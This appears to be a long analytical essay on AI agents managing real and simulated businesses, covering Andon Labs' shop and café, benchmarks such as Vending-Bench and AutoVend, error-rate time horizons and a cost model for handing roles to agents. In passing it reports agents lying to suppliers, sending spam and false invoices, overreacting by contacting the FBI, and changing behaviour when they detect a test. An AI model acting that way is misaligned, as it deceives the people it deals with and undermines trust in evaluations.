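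One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the employee said they would get in at 10:45, Luna answered "no problem at all" and added that the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder.

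Eventually, an Andon Labs staff member asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not think the case warranted dismissal yet, because no earlier formal step was on file, but it offered to go further if the lab saw a reason to. The staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna then recommended letting the employee go. People at Andon Labs, the legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

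Petersson admitted to Time that the staff member's question was "a leading question" which signalled the outcome he wanted. This weakens the claim that Luna decided anything. The agents in Anthropic's office gave way to customers who pushed them, and an agent with the same weakness would probably recommend dismissal once its principal hinted at it, whatever the employee's record. Andon Labs could have tested this by giving Luna the same file with a neutral question, or with a hint that the employee deserved another chance. The firm says most models would have made the same decision, but that may be due as much to the leading question as to the 17 late arrivals.

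Luna also departed from its own handbook, first in the employee's favour and then against them. The handbook allowed a written warning after the third late arrival, but Luna proposed a verbal one after the seventeenth. It then went straight to dismissal, based on offline conversations it had no record of. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, but this is hard to reconcile with Luna's remark that there was no formal step on file.

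The incident with the empty shop came after all this, when the lab had already approved the decision to let the employee go. The camera footage only added to the grounds for that decision. In its report to the Board, Luna wrote that the employee's absence "reinforces the separation already greenlit".

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the AI fires the employee for repeated lateness. The summary leaves out the search for the handbook, the leading question and the human review. Anyone who uses such entries to measure how much authority AI managers have will therefore miscount this one.

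Luna was too lenient in this case, which was unfair to anyone who came on time. Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed this person much sooner, and an employee who still works at the shop agrees. Petersson doubts that this leniency will last, because developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and to follow goals". Nothing Luna has done so far supports that prediction, although later Claude models have behaved more ruthlessly in his firm's simulations.

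### The founders' claims and the accounts

Petersson expects AI to run whole companies in the future and to employ people for the physical work. His claim that humans could hardly run his office vending machines better, even if true, doesn't apply to a shop or a café, because the machines need no staff schedule and their customers already work in the building. Andon Market and the café had to attract people from the street, and neither has done so at a profit.

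The founders never expected Andon Market to make a profit early on, and they published the errors themselves. They argue that the models will improve enough during the three-year lease to make the store profitable. But the balance fell by about $7,000 a month between late April and mid-August, and at that rate the money would run out in the spring of 2027, before the lease ends.

Workers at the San Francisco shop are less content than Grzelczak. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, citing Time's interview, reports that one called working under Luna "nauseating" and said he was there because he needed work. He also described Luna as lenient, so he seemed to object to having an AI boss at all rather than to harsh treatment, and better scheduling wouldn't change that. But the published testimony comes from only a few people. Andon Labs also guarantees their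 pay and has promised that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, which an ordinary employer might not do. Its launch post qualified the promise with "for now," according to Lichtenberg's report in Fortune (2026).

The losses are also difficult to interpret. There is only one shop and one café, and Andon Labs didn't open a similar business with a human manager for comparison. Many new boutiques lose money in their first five months, so a fall of $38,814 might be normal for Cow Hollow, or even good. A fair test would need several pairs of similar shops with the same budget and rent, with an AI managing one shop in each pair and a person managing the other. Comparing Luna with Mona isn't enough, because they run on different models in different cities and sell different things. Andon Labs also chose at least one of the sites. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the firm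 signed the San Francisco lease before handing the rest over to Luna. If too few shoppers on that street want candles, the lab's choice of location is partly responsible.

Publicity distorts sales at both the store and the café. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store, Andon Market, beyond marketing the start-up behind it. The store's website advertises its coverage in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. This free coverage brings in visitors an ordinary gift shop would not get, though some come to look at the AI and buy nothing. The same curiosity probably drew much of the café's early crowd. The November figures, from after the novelty had worn off, may better reflect local demand for Mona's coffee.

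Tuutti adds a figure that neither of Anthropic's reports on its office shop provided. On many days, the café's token costs, the fees for the text that the model reads and writes, match or exceed the day's revenue. That revenue is very low because the café gets fewer than 10 purchases a day, and a human manager's wages in Stockholm would exceed it too, probably by much more. Mona may well be cheaper than a human manager, but the café would still need to sell more coffee to survive.

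## What simulated businesses measure

In a simulation, Andon Labs can run the same period again with a different manager, which it can't do with its real gift shop or café. Every model starts with the same money and the same rules, and researchers can repeat a run as often as their budget allows. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at between $104 and $810 in model fees, depending on the model. That is far less than a month's rent for the real shop.

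The drawback is that the simulation's designers decide how customers and suppliers behave, so a high score shows that an agent can run the business those designers imagined.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulation that supplied the code for Anthropic's office shop, appeared in February 2025. It gave an agent $500 and a twelve-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather, season, day of the week and the variety on offer.

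Each of these jobs is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for months. Its context window held only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments).

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it made money in only three of them and ended the worst with $476. Even the leading models sold nothing in some runs. One person, who played for five hours with no preparation, finished with $844. Two models averaged more than that, but one person is a weak standard for human performance, and this person's run covered only 67 simulated days, compared with 222 for the longest model run.

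In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered before the stock had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It misread the rules and treated ten days without sales as failure. It then wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the context window filling up, so more memory would probably not have prevented them. The same may be true of some of the Stockholm café's ordering errors, although its agent runs on a much later model.

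Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the task harder. It lasts a full simulated year, suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A year with Astra costs $810 in fees and a year with Sol costs $104, so Astra's lead over Sol falls from $1,087 to $381 after fees.

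The long-run breakdowns have become less of a problem for the highest-scoring models. In 2025, every model used its tools less as the simulation went on. Andon Labs now reports that the best models work at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and stand out for getting good prices from suppliers, which some of them do by lying.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. The published results don't show anyone earning that much. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds that they rise by $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may well not be linear.

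A newer problem is that models recognise the test. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relayed a post by Andon Labs on how Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model correctly remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

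The model's suspicion may have made it timid, or it may simply be a timid buyer, and nobody can tell which from the score. The problem extends beyond vending machines. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43% of its audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. A firm needs that information to predict how the model would treat its real money.

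### AutoVend

Vending-Bench simulates one vending machine, with customers whose habits GPT-4o generated. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 machines in factories, campuses, apartment blocks, hotels, sports venues and offices. The agent starts with 40,000 Chinese yuan and empty shelves, and runs the network for 180 simulated days. It chooses from 1,372 products, orders stock to a shared warehouse, and sends staff to move it to the machines.

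The researchers fitted demand to six months of sales records from 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 items. In simplified form, a product's pull on customers at a given machine is:

pull = base popularity × √(share of machine filled) × min(1, units on shelf ÷ 5) × (price ÷ reference price)^−elasticity

Weather and holidays adjust the result. Full machines sell more, and a product with fewer than five units on display loses some of its appeal. Price elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5, depending on the site. At 3, a 10% price rise cuts a product's appeal by about a quarter.

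Only part of this formula comes from the records. When Shi and colleagues tested the model on eight weeks of sales it had not seen, it predicted total volume to within 0.7%. Its error for a single machine in a single week was 47%, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the previous month's average. But the researchers chose the elasticities, the profit margins and the effect of a full machine themselves. An agent that sets prices well in AutoVend has therefore learned how the researchers assumed customers react to prices.

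The score is the agent's final net assets, which are its cash plus its unexpired stock valued at cost. Buying stock doesn't change the score, because it only turns cash into goods. Selling above cost raises it. Storage, visits, daily fees, fines and expired goods lower it.

#### How a sensible order loses money

Suppose an office vending machine sells two bottles a day of a drink that expires 30 days after it reaches the warehouse. Each bottle costs 3.25 CNY and sells for 5 CNY, a margin within AutoVend's range for drinks. To avoid running out, the agent orders 100 bottles. Staff put 30 in the machine right away and 30 more after 15 days.

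Each day that staff visit a machine costs 35 CNY, and storing a bottle in the warehouse costs 0.03 CNY a day. After 30 days the machine has sold 60 bottles and the remaining 40 have expired. The first line of the table shows the result in CNY, assuming staff made both visits for this drink alone. The other two lines show smaller orders.

| Order | Profit on 60 sales | Visits | Storage | Expired stock | Total |
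|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bottles, two visits | 105.00 | −70.00 | −49.50 | −130.00 | −144.50 |
| 60 bottles, two visits | 105.00 | −70.00 | −13.50 | 0 | 21.50 |
| 60 bottles, one visit | 105.00 | −35.00 | 0 | 0 | 70.00 |

The large order would be less of a mistake for a snack that keeps for 90 days. The loss also doesn't show up in the agent's net assets when it orders, because the 40 surplus bottles count as 130 CNY of stock until they expire. With the third option, if sales are slow, expired bottles stay in the machine, and the agent is fined 1,000 CNY for each one a customer buys, which is more than the profit on 570 bottles.

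The agents also made worse decisions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff to a campus machine on two consecutive days, the second time to add four items. Each visit cost 35 CNY, and the machine had earned 5.14 CNY between them. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. It ordered 80 more units of one of those products even though it had no recorded sales of that product in the period and already had 2,158 units in the warehouse, which cost about 65 CNY a day to store.

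#### The models against a rule-based program

Shi and colleagues ran each model three times and compared its average result with that of a conventional inventory program. They report gains per dollar of model fees but not the fees themselves, so the costs below are approximate, calculated by dividing each model's average gain by its gain per dollar.

| Manager | Terminal net assets (CNY) | Model fees per run |
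|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | about $241 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | none |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | about $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | about $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | about $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | about $27 |

All 15 runs made a profit, so the agents could run the business. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, which it did in all three of its runs. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic had released that autumn, lost to the program in all 12 of theirs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their losses.

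The program uses ideas that are decades old. It estimates demand for each product from the past 30 days, sets a stock target by weighing the potential profit from missed sales against the potential loss on unsold stock, and refills the machines to that target every week. In the textbook version, the right amount covers demand with probability *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*), where *u* is the profit lost on each missed sale and *o* is the loss on each unsold unit. For the drink above, that is 1.75 ÷ (1.75 + 3.25), or 35%. A shopkeeper who can't keep unsold drinks for the next period should therefore expect to sell out about two times in three.

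The models missed this balance in different directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of site-days. This resembles Claude Fable 5.2's small orders in Vending-Bench 2, although two models in two simulations are too few to establish a pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its machines stocked but wasted the most. Experience didn't help much. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning.

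GPT-6.1 Sol finished 47% ahead of the program, but part of that lead may come from the simulation's assumption that fuller machines sell faster. The agents' instructions include this assumption, and GPT-6.1 Sol kept its machines 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the program. The researchers chose a demand formula whose square root rewards fuller machines. The advantage would shrink in a building where people buy the same snacks from a half-full machine as from a full one.

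Shi and colleagues also rank the models by gain per dollar of fees, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes first by a wide margin. This ranking matters little to an owner, because GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $238 more per run than Flash (roughly 1,700 CNY at seven yuan to the dollar) but ends with 175,430 CNY more.

The result weakens the case for putting an agent in charge of stock just because it is more intelligent than a spreadsheet. When sales data are good and costs are known, the old program is cheaper, more predictable and better than most of the models tested. But Shi and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and they ran all the models in the same simulated world. The program also can't answer a customer or look for a new supplier. The obvious arrangement is for an agent to do those things and let the program calculate the orders, much as Anthropic's compulsory checks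 took some decisions away from Claudius. AutoVend's agents had a database and a notebook but no such program, so it doesn't show how well the combination would work.

### Other simulated shops

Shi and colleagues describe how several similar tests differ. RetailBench simulates a supermarket with ageing stock and limited cash. MerchantBench and StoreBench each simulate a single online store, and in MerchantBench some consequences of a decision arrive much later than others. Business Arena simulates a shop that sells across borders and traces gains and losses to particular actions. E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online stores that share a warehouse and receive customers' payments late.

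The agent doesn't pay for someone to visit a shelf in any of these simulations, whereas in AutoVend that cost makes many small orders unprofitable. Good scores in an online store may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can run vending machines, and the reverse is probably true.

### What the simulations leave out

AutoVend represents staff only as a charge of 35 CNY. They never arrive late, ask for leave or quit, so the simulation doesn't test managing staff, the work that Luna and Mona have done worst. It represents the law only as a fine for expired food, which the instructions explain in advance. It therefore doesn't test whether agents notice that a law might exist, as they needed to with the onion contract.

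AutoVend's customers can't talk to the agent, so they can't persuade it to give them discounts. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers and unhappy customers, but not a building full of people who enjoy fooling the agent and share tips on how to do it.

AutoVend also leaves out reputation. Its demand formula depends on what is in the machine today, so a machine that sits empty for a week loses that week's sales, but customers return as usual once it is restocked. Real office workers might have started bringing their own drinks by then.

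Above all, both simulations supply customers who buy from any machine with suitable goods at reasonable prices, while a new shop or café has to find its own customers.

### Simulated scores and real money

The first comparison between simulated and real results was discouraging. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average in the Vending-Bench simulation. A month later its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, began running Anthropic's office shop and lost money, largely through special orders and haggling, which the simulation left out.

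In later trials, agents had to start businesses from nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven agents, each with $300 and a computer, tried to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real transactions and around $2,800 on model fees. Some sent spam and false invoices. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. In Vending-Bench, waiting for the next day is reasonable once the machine is full, but a business without customers gains nothing by waiting. One of the seven agents was Grok 4.5, which had finished its simulated year with $3,887.

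Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented and ran, five per company. All 15 lost money, with average losses of $89 for OpenAI's model, $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, gives the starting capital as $1,000 and the length as 77 hours. It identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's as Claude Fable 5.2.

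This order matches the simulation's ranking by losses, where an earlier version of Astra came first and Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, but ranking by sales reverses it. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, and Astra made none. Astra lost the least because it bought no advertising, and an agent that did nothing would have lost even less.

Three days is also too short to judge a business, and starting one is a different job from keeping a machine stocked. A proper test of the simulations would put the same five or six models in charge of similar real machines for several months and compare their real and simulated rankings. Nobody appears to have done this. For now, Andon Labs mainly uses its real businesses to improve its simulations. Its founders told Observer that they revise their benchmarks based on what goes wrong in the real shop, and the company added dishonest suppliers and refund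 demands to Vending-Bench 2 because of what it learned from its office vending machines.

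## What decides whether a role can be handed over

A shop owner deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds or order stock has to compare it with whoever does the job now, because the agent's score in a simulation isn't enough to decide. If the agent is cheaper but makes more mistakes, whether it is the better choice depends on how much a mistake costs.

### The hand-over condition

Handing a decision to an agent pays when

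c_A + m + q_A·L < c_H + q_H·L

Here c_A is the cost of running the agent for one decision, and c_H is the cost of having a person make it. The checking cost, m, is what the owner spends on supervising the agent. The error rates of the agent and the person are q_A and q_H, and L is the average loss from an error. The agent has to be cheaper even after the owner has paid for its supervision and its mistakes.

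This table uses invented figures for a shop where the agent makes four times as many errors as a person, both on refunds and on supplier orders.

| Decision | Who makes it | Running cost | Checking cost | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Person | $4.00 | none | 1% × $40 = $0.40 | $4.40 |
| Refund | Agent | $0.30 | $0.20 | 4% × $40 = $1.60 | $2.10 |
| Supplier order | Person | $30 | none | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | $80 |
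| Supplier order | Agent | $2 | $3 | 4% × $5,000 = $200 | $205 |
| Supplier order | Agent, with human approval | $2 | $12 | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | $64 |

The owner should hand over refunds, but supplier orders only if a person approves each one. The $12 approval replaces the $3 check.

When the agent makes more errors than the person, the condition can be rearranged to give the largest loss at which handing over still pays:

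L < (c_H − c_A − m) ÷ (q_A − q_H)

An agent that places supplier orders without approval saves $25 per order but raises the error rate by three percentage points, to 4%, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs less than about $833. If a mistake costs $5,000, the agent's error rate would have to fall to 1.5% to break even.

Approving orders without checking them would undo this gain. The approver has to catch about two-thirds of the agent's errors for the arrangement to cost no more than having a person do the job. If the approver catches only half, each order costs $114, compared with $80 for a person.

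The owner can also reduce the loss from each mistake rather than the error rate. If a spending limit caps that loss at $500, the agent working without approval costs $25 per order and the person costs $35. The $80 purchase limit on the vending agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom works this way, although a person still has to handle larger purchases.

Owners know their wage bill but can only estimate most of the other terms. The running cost isn't always small, as the Stockholm café's model fees show. The agent's error rate is even harder to estimate.

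### How often agents fail at longer work

The best-known evidence on error rates comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to agents, and fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results as time horizons. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent may take far less time than the person.

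Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task set has few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. Even after METR enlarged the set in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours and warns that higher values are unreliable with those tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

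A shop can't use an agent that gets half its orders wrong. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's chart is based on 50% success and so doesn't measure reliable performance at all. To use the chart, an owner needs to know how much shorter a task has to be before the agent rarely fails.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. The 50% horizon, *h*, is then a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length *t* is

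S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed at half of four-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about 1.3 hours.

This prediction can be tested against METR's figures. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both horizons for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both for Claude Opus 4.5. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

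| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 minutes | at least 309 minutes | about 240 minutes |

All three models do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, as earlier models did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The half-life model implies they should be about three times shorter.

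In February 2026, Ord revised his view because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

S(t) = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the curve drops faster for short tasks and more slowly for long ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* clusters around 0.6 for AI agents and is about 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, GPT-5's 80% horizon should be 21 minutes, close to the measured 25. Claude Opus 4.5's should be 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27. Ord says he is puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5's result and suspects there is too little data on it.

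The choice of curve matters even more at the success rates a business needs. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the agent's 99% horizon is about four minutes under the half-life model and about 15 seconds if *k* is 0.6. Ord adds that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

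The 4% error rate in the invented example may therefore be too low. If a supplier order takes a person an hour, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 17 hours to reach that rate under the half-life model, and about 112 hours if *k* is 0.6. But METR measures software work, and ordering soft drinks may be easier for an agent than an hour of programming.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Ord infers from the shape of the curve that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's horizon curves can't establish this. Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard for an agent and half are easy, and its chance of failing per minute stays constant within each task. As the tasks get longer, its success rate first drops quickly because it fails the hard ones, then more slowly because nearly all its remaining successes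 are on easy ones. The average curve then looks as if the risk falls during a task, even though it stays constant within each one.

An agent's error rate seems to depend more on which task it gets than on luck in a particular run. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao takes this figure from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

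Zhao estimates from repeated runs that, for five leading models in METR's earlier data, the risk may even rise during a task. Another explanation is that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. The estimates also assume that runs of the same task in different batches are independent, which the data can't confirm.

This pattern lets an owner find out by trial which decisions the agent reliably gets right, and hand over only those. But running the same agent twice and comparing the answers won't catch many mistakes, for the same reason that Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius.

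A test of office work gives a rough figure for the error rate. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every attempt at every question had an independent 91% chance of being right, a model would get about 62.5% of the questions right all five times. If some questions are harder than others, Astra's average accuracy per attempt must be lower than 91%. Its error rate was thus at least 9%, more than twice the rate in the invented example, though these questions may be harder than a typical refund.

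Task length is a poor guide to which decisions are safe to hand over. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Many of a shopkeeper's decisions, such as answering a complaint or reordering crisps, probably fall within that range. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents doing its researchers' real tasks had a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

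Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. After the full tenfold correction, the benchmark-based estimates would still be three to four times too long.

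METR's figures also depend on how it timed people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic timing error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether one is good enough today, which is what the owner needs to know.

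### Why a role is harder to judge than a long task

Even with an accurate horizon, an owner couldn't predict how an agent will do in a role. A month of shopkeeping at 40 hours a week is about 160 hours of human work, or ten half-lives for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. Under the half-life model, that agent would have about one chance in a thousand of finishing the month. Claudius ran on a far weaker model and finished its month, though at a loss. A METR task ends in success or failure, but a shop can stay open after selling a metal cube too cheaply.

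Whether an agent can take over a role depends partly on how often it makes errors and how quickly someone corrects them. If an agent running a shop makes one error a day and people take ten days to find and correct each one, the shop has about ten uncorrected errors at any time. If they take one day, it has about one, even though the agent makes errors just as often.

Other features of a role make it harder than a task. A manager has to work with prices and promises set earlier, and the owner may want something different next month. A customer and the owner may disagree about whether a refund was right, so there may be no agreed way to score the decision. Kwa, West and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. A shop manager faces both problems. Marcus makes a related point about software engineers, whose job may include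 overseeing projects for months or years.

Tests on real work support this caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

A short trial may also miss the point at which an agent breaks down. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on work of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, success fell roughly as Ord's original model predicts, with a constant chance of failure at each step. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. An owner who tried such an agent for two weeks might see no problem and give it a budget for the year.

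### What else changes the sum

The cost of an error depends on how quickly someone notices it. Suppose an agent prices an item $5 too low and the shop sells ten a day. An owner who checks every evening loses $50, while one who waits for the monthly accounts loses $1,500.

Slow feedback can also raise the error rate, because models are harder to train on work whose results take a long time to confirm. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although models continued to improve quickly at work that software can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An agent will therefore probably be better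 at keeping a shop's shelves full than at choosing what kind of shop to open.

If the owner can undo an error, the loss may be no more than the cost of undoing it. The Stockholm café might have been able to return its 3,000 rubber gloves, but it could not have returned stale bread. An owner can therefore split a single role, letting the agent place orders that the supplier will cancel for free and requiring approval for the rest.

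The error rate also depends on how hard other people try to cheat. The refund agent in the invented example stops being worthwhile once its error rate passes 9.75%. If customers learn that it accepts any complaint, they could push the rate well above that. Claudius faced this kind of pressure as soon as Anthropic's employees could talk to it. It refused to explain how to make harmful substances, but it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An agent that refuses dangerous requests may still give in to a persistent haggler.

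Roles that involve physical work still need people. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A café with an AI manager therefore still has to pay baristas, and can save at most the cost of the human manager. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, which matters if the agent has to order through a supplier's website.

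Some decisions, such as signing Andon Market's lease, need a person's licence or signature, however good the agent is. Checking everything properly before signing may cost nearly as much as doing the work without an agent, but if the person signs without reading, liability rules determine who pays for a mistake.

### Is it enough to match a human?

Anthropic's standard for adoption was that an AI need only compete with human performance at a lower cost. The hand-over condition supports this when the agent and the person make equally many errors and those errors are equally expensive. Losses from errors then cancel out, and the agent is the better choice whenever its running and checking costs are lower than the person's. The standard is too strict when errors are cheap, as with the refund agent, which is still worth using although it makes four times as many errors as the person.

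The standard fails when serious errors are rare and very expensive. Suppose a person and an agent each get 1% of decisions wrong. The person's errors cost $100 each. The agent's cost $20 each, except for one error in a thousand, which costs $1 million. In a trial of 1,000 decisions, the agent would make about ten errors, and there is a 99% chance that none would cost $1 million. Its errors would then appear to cost a fifth as much as the person's, though their true average is about $1,020, ten times as much.

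Testing is a slow way to rule out rare errors. If an agent makes 300 decisions without a serious error, the owner can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 decisions without a serious error, more than any small shop will ever need to make. A fair comparison has to include the rare, ruinous mistakes that people make too. But owners have long experience of what human managers get wrong, and they can limit the risk with insurance, spending limits and references from previous employers. An agent's worst mistakes may be of a new kind, and its model may change before anyone has seen enough of them to know what to expect.

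The standard also fails when many firms' agents share the same errors. If each of 1,000 shops has its own human manager who places a bad order one day in a hundred, about ten shops place one on a typical day. If all the shops instead use agents with the same flaw, they could go 99 days without a bad order and then all place one on the hundredth. Each shop averages one bad order per hundred days in both cases, but a supplier can cope with ten bad orders in a day far more easily than with 1,000.

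## Which roles come first, sector by sector

If the hand-over condition is right, firms should first give agents the roles where mistakes do little harm, are noticed quickly and are easy to undo, even if agents are better at other roles. Customer service, software, advertising and pricing roughly fit that description, and firms have already given agents parts of all four. Purchasing, bookkeeping, online shops and shopping on a customer's behalf come next. Managing a small shop with staff comes later, and licensed, dangerous or manual work comes last.

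Deployments match this order fairly well. Exposure scores and tests of professional work suggest a different order because neither measures how serious a mistake would be, though people often cite them as evidence of what AI will take over.

### What exposure leaves out

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so. Anthropic reports that exposure on this measure is 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones.

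Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) adds a measure based on use, called observed exposure. It counts a task only if a language model could do it in theory and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

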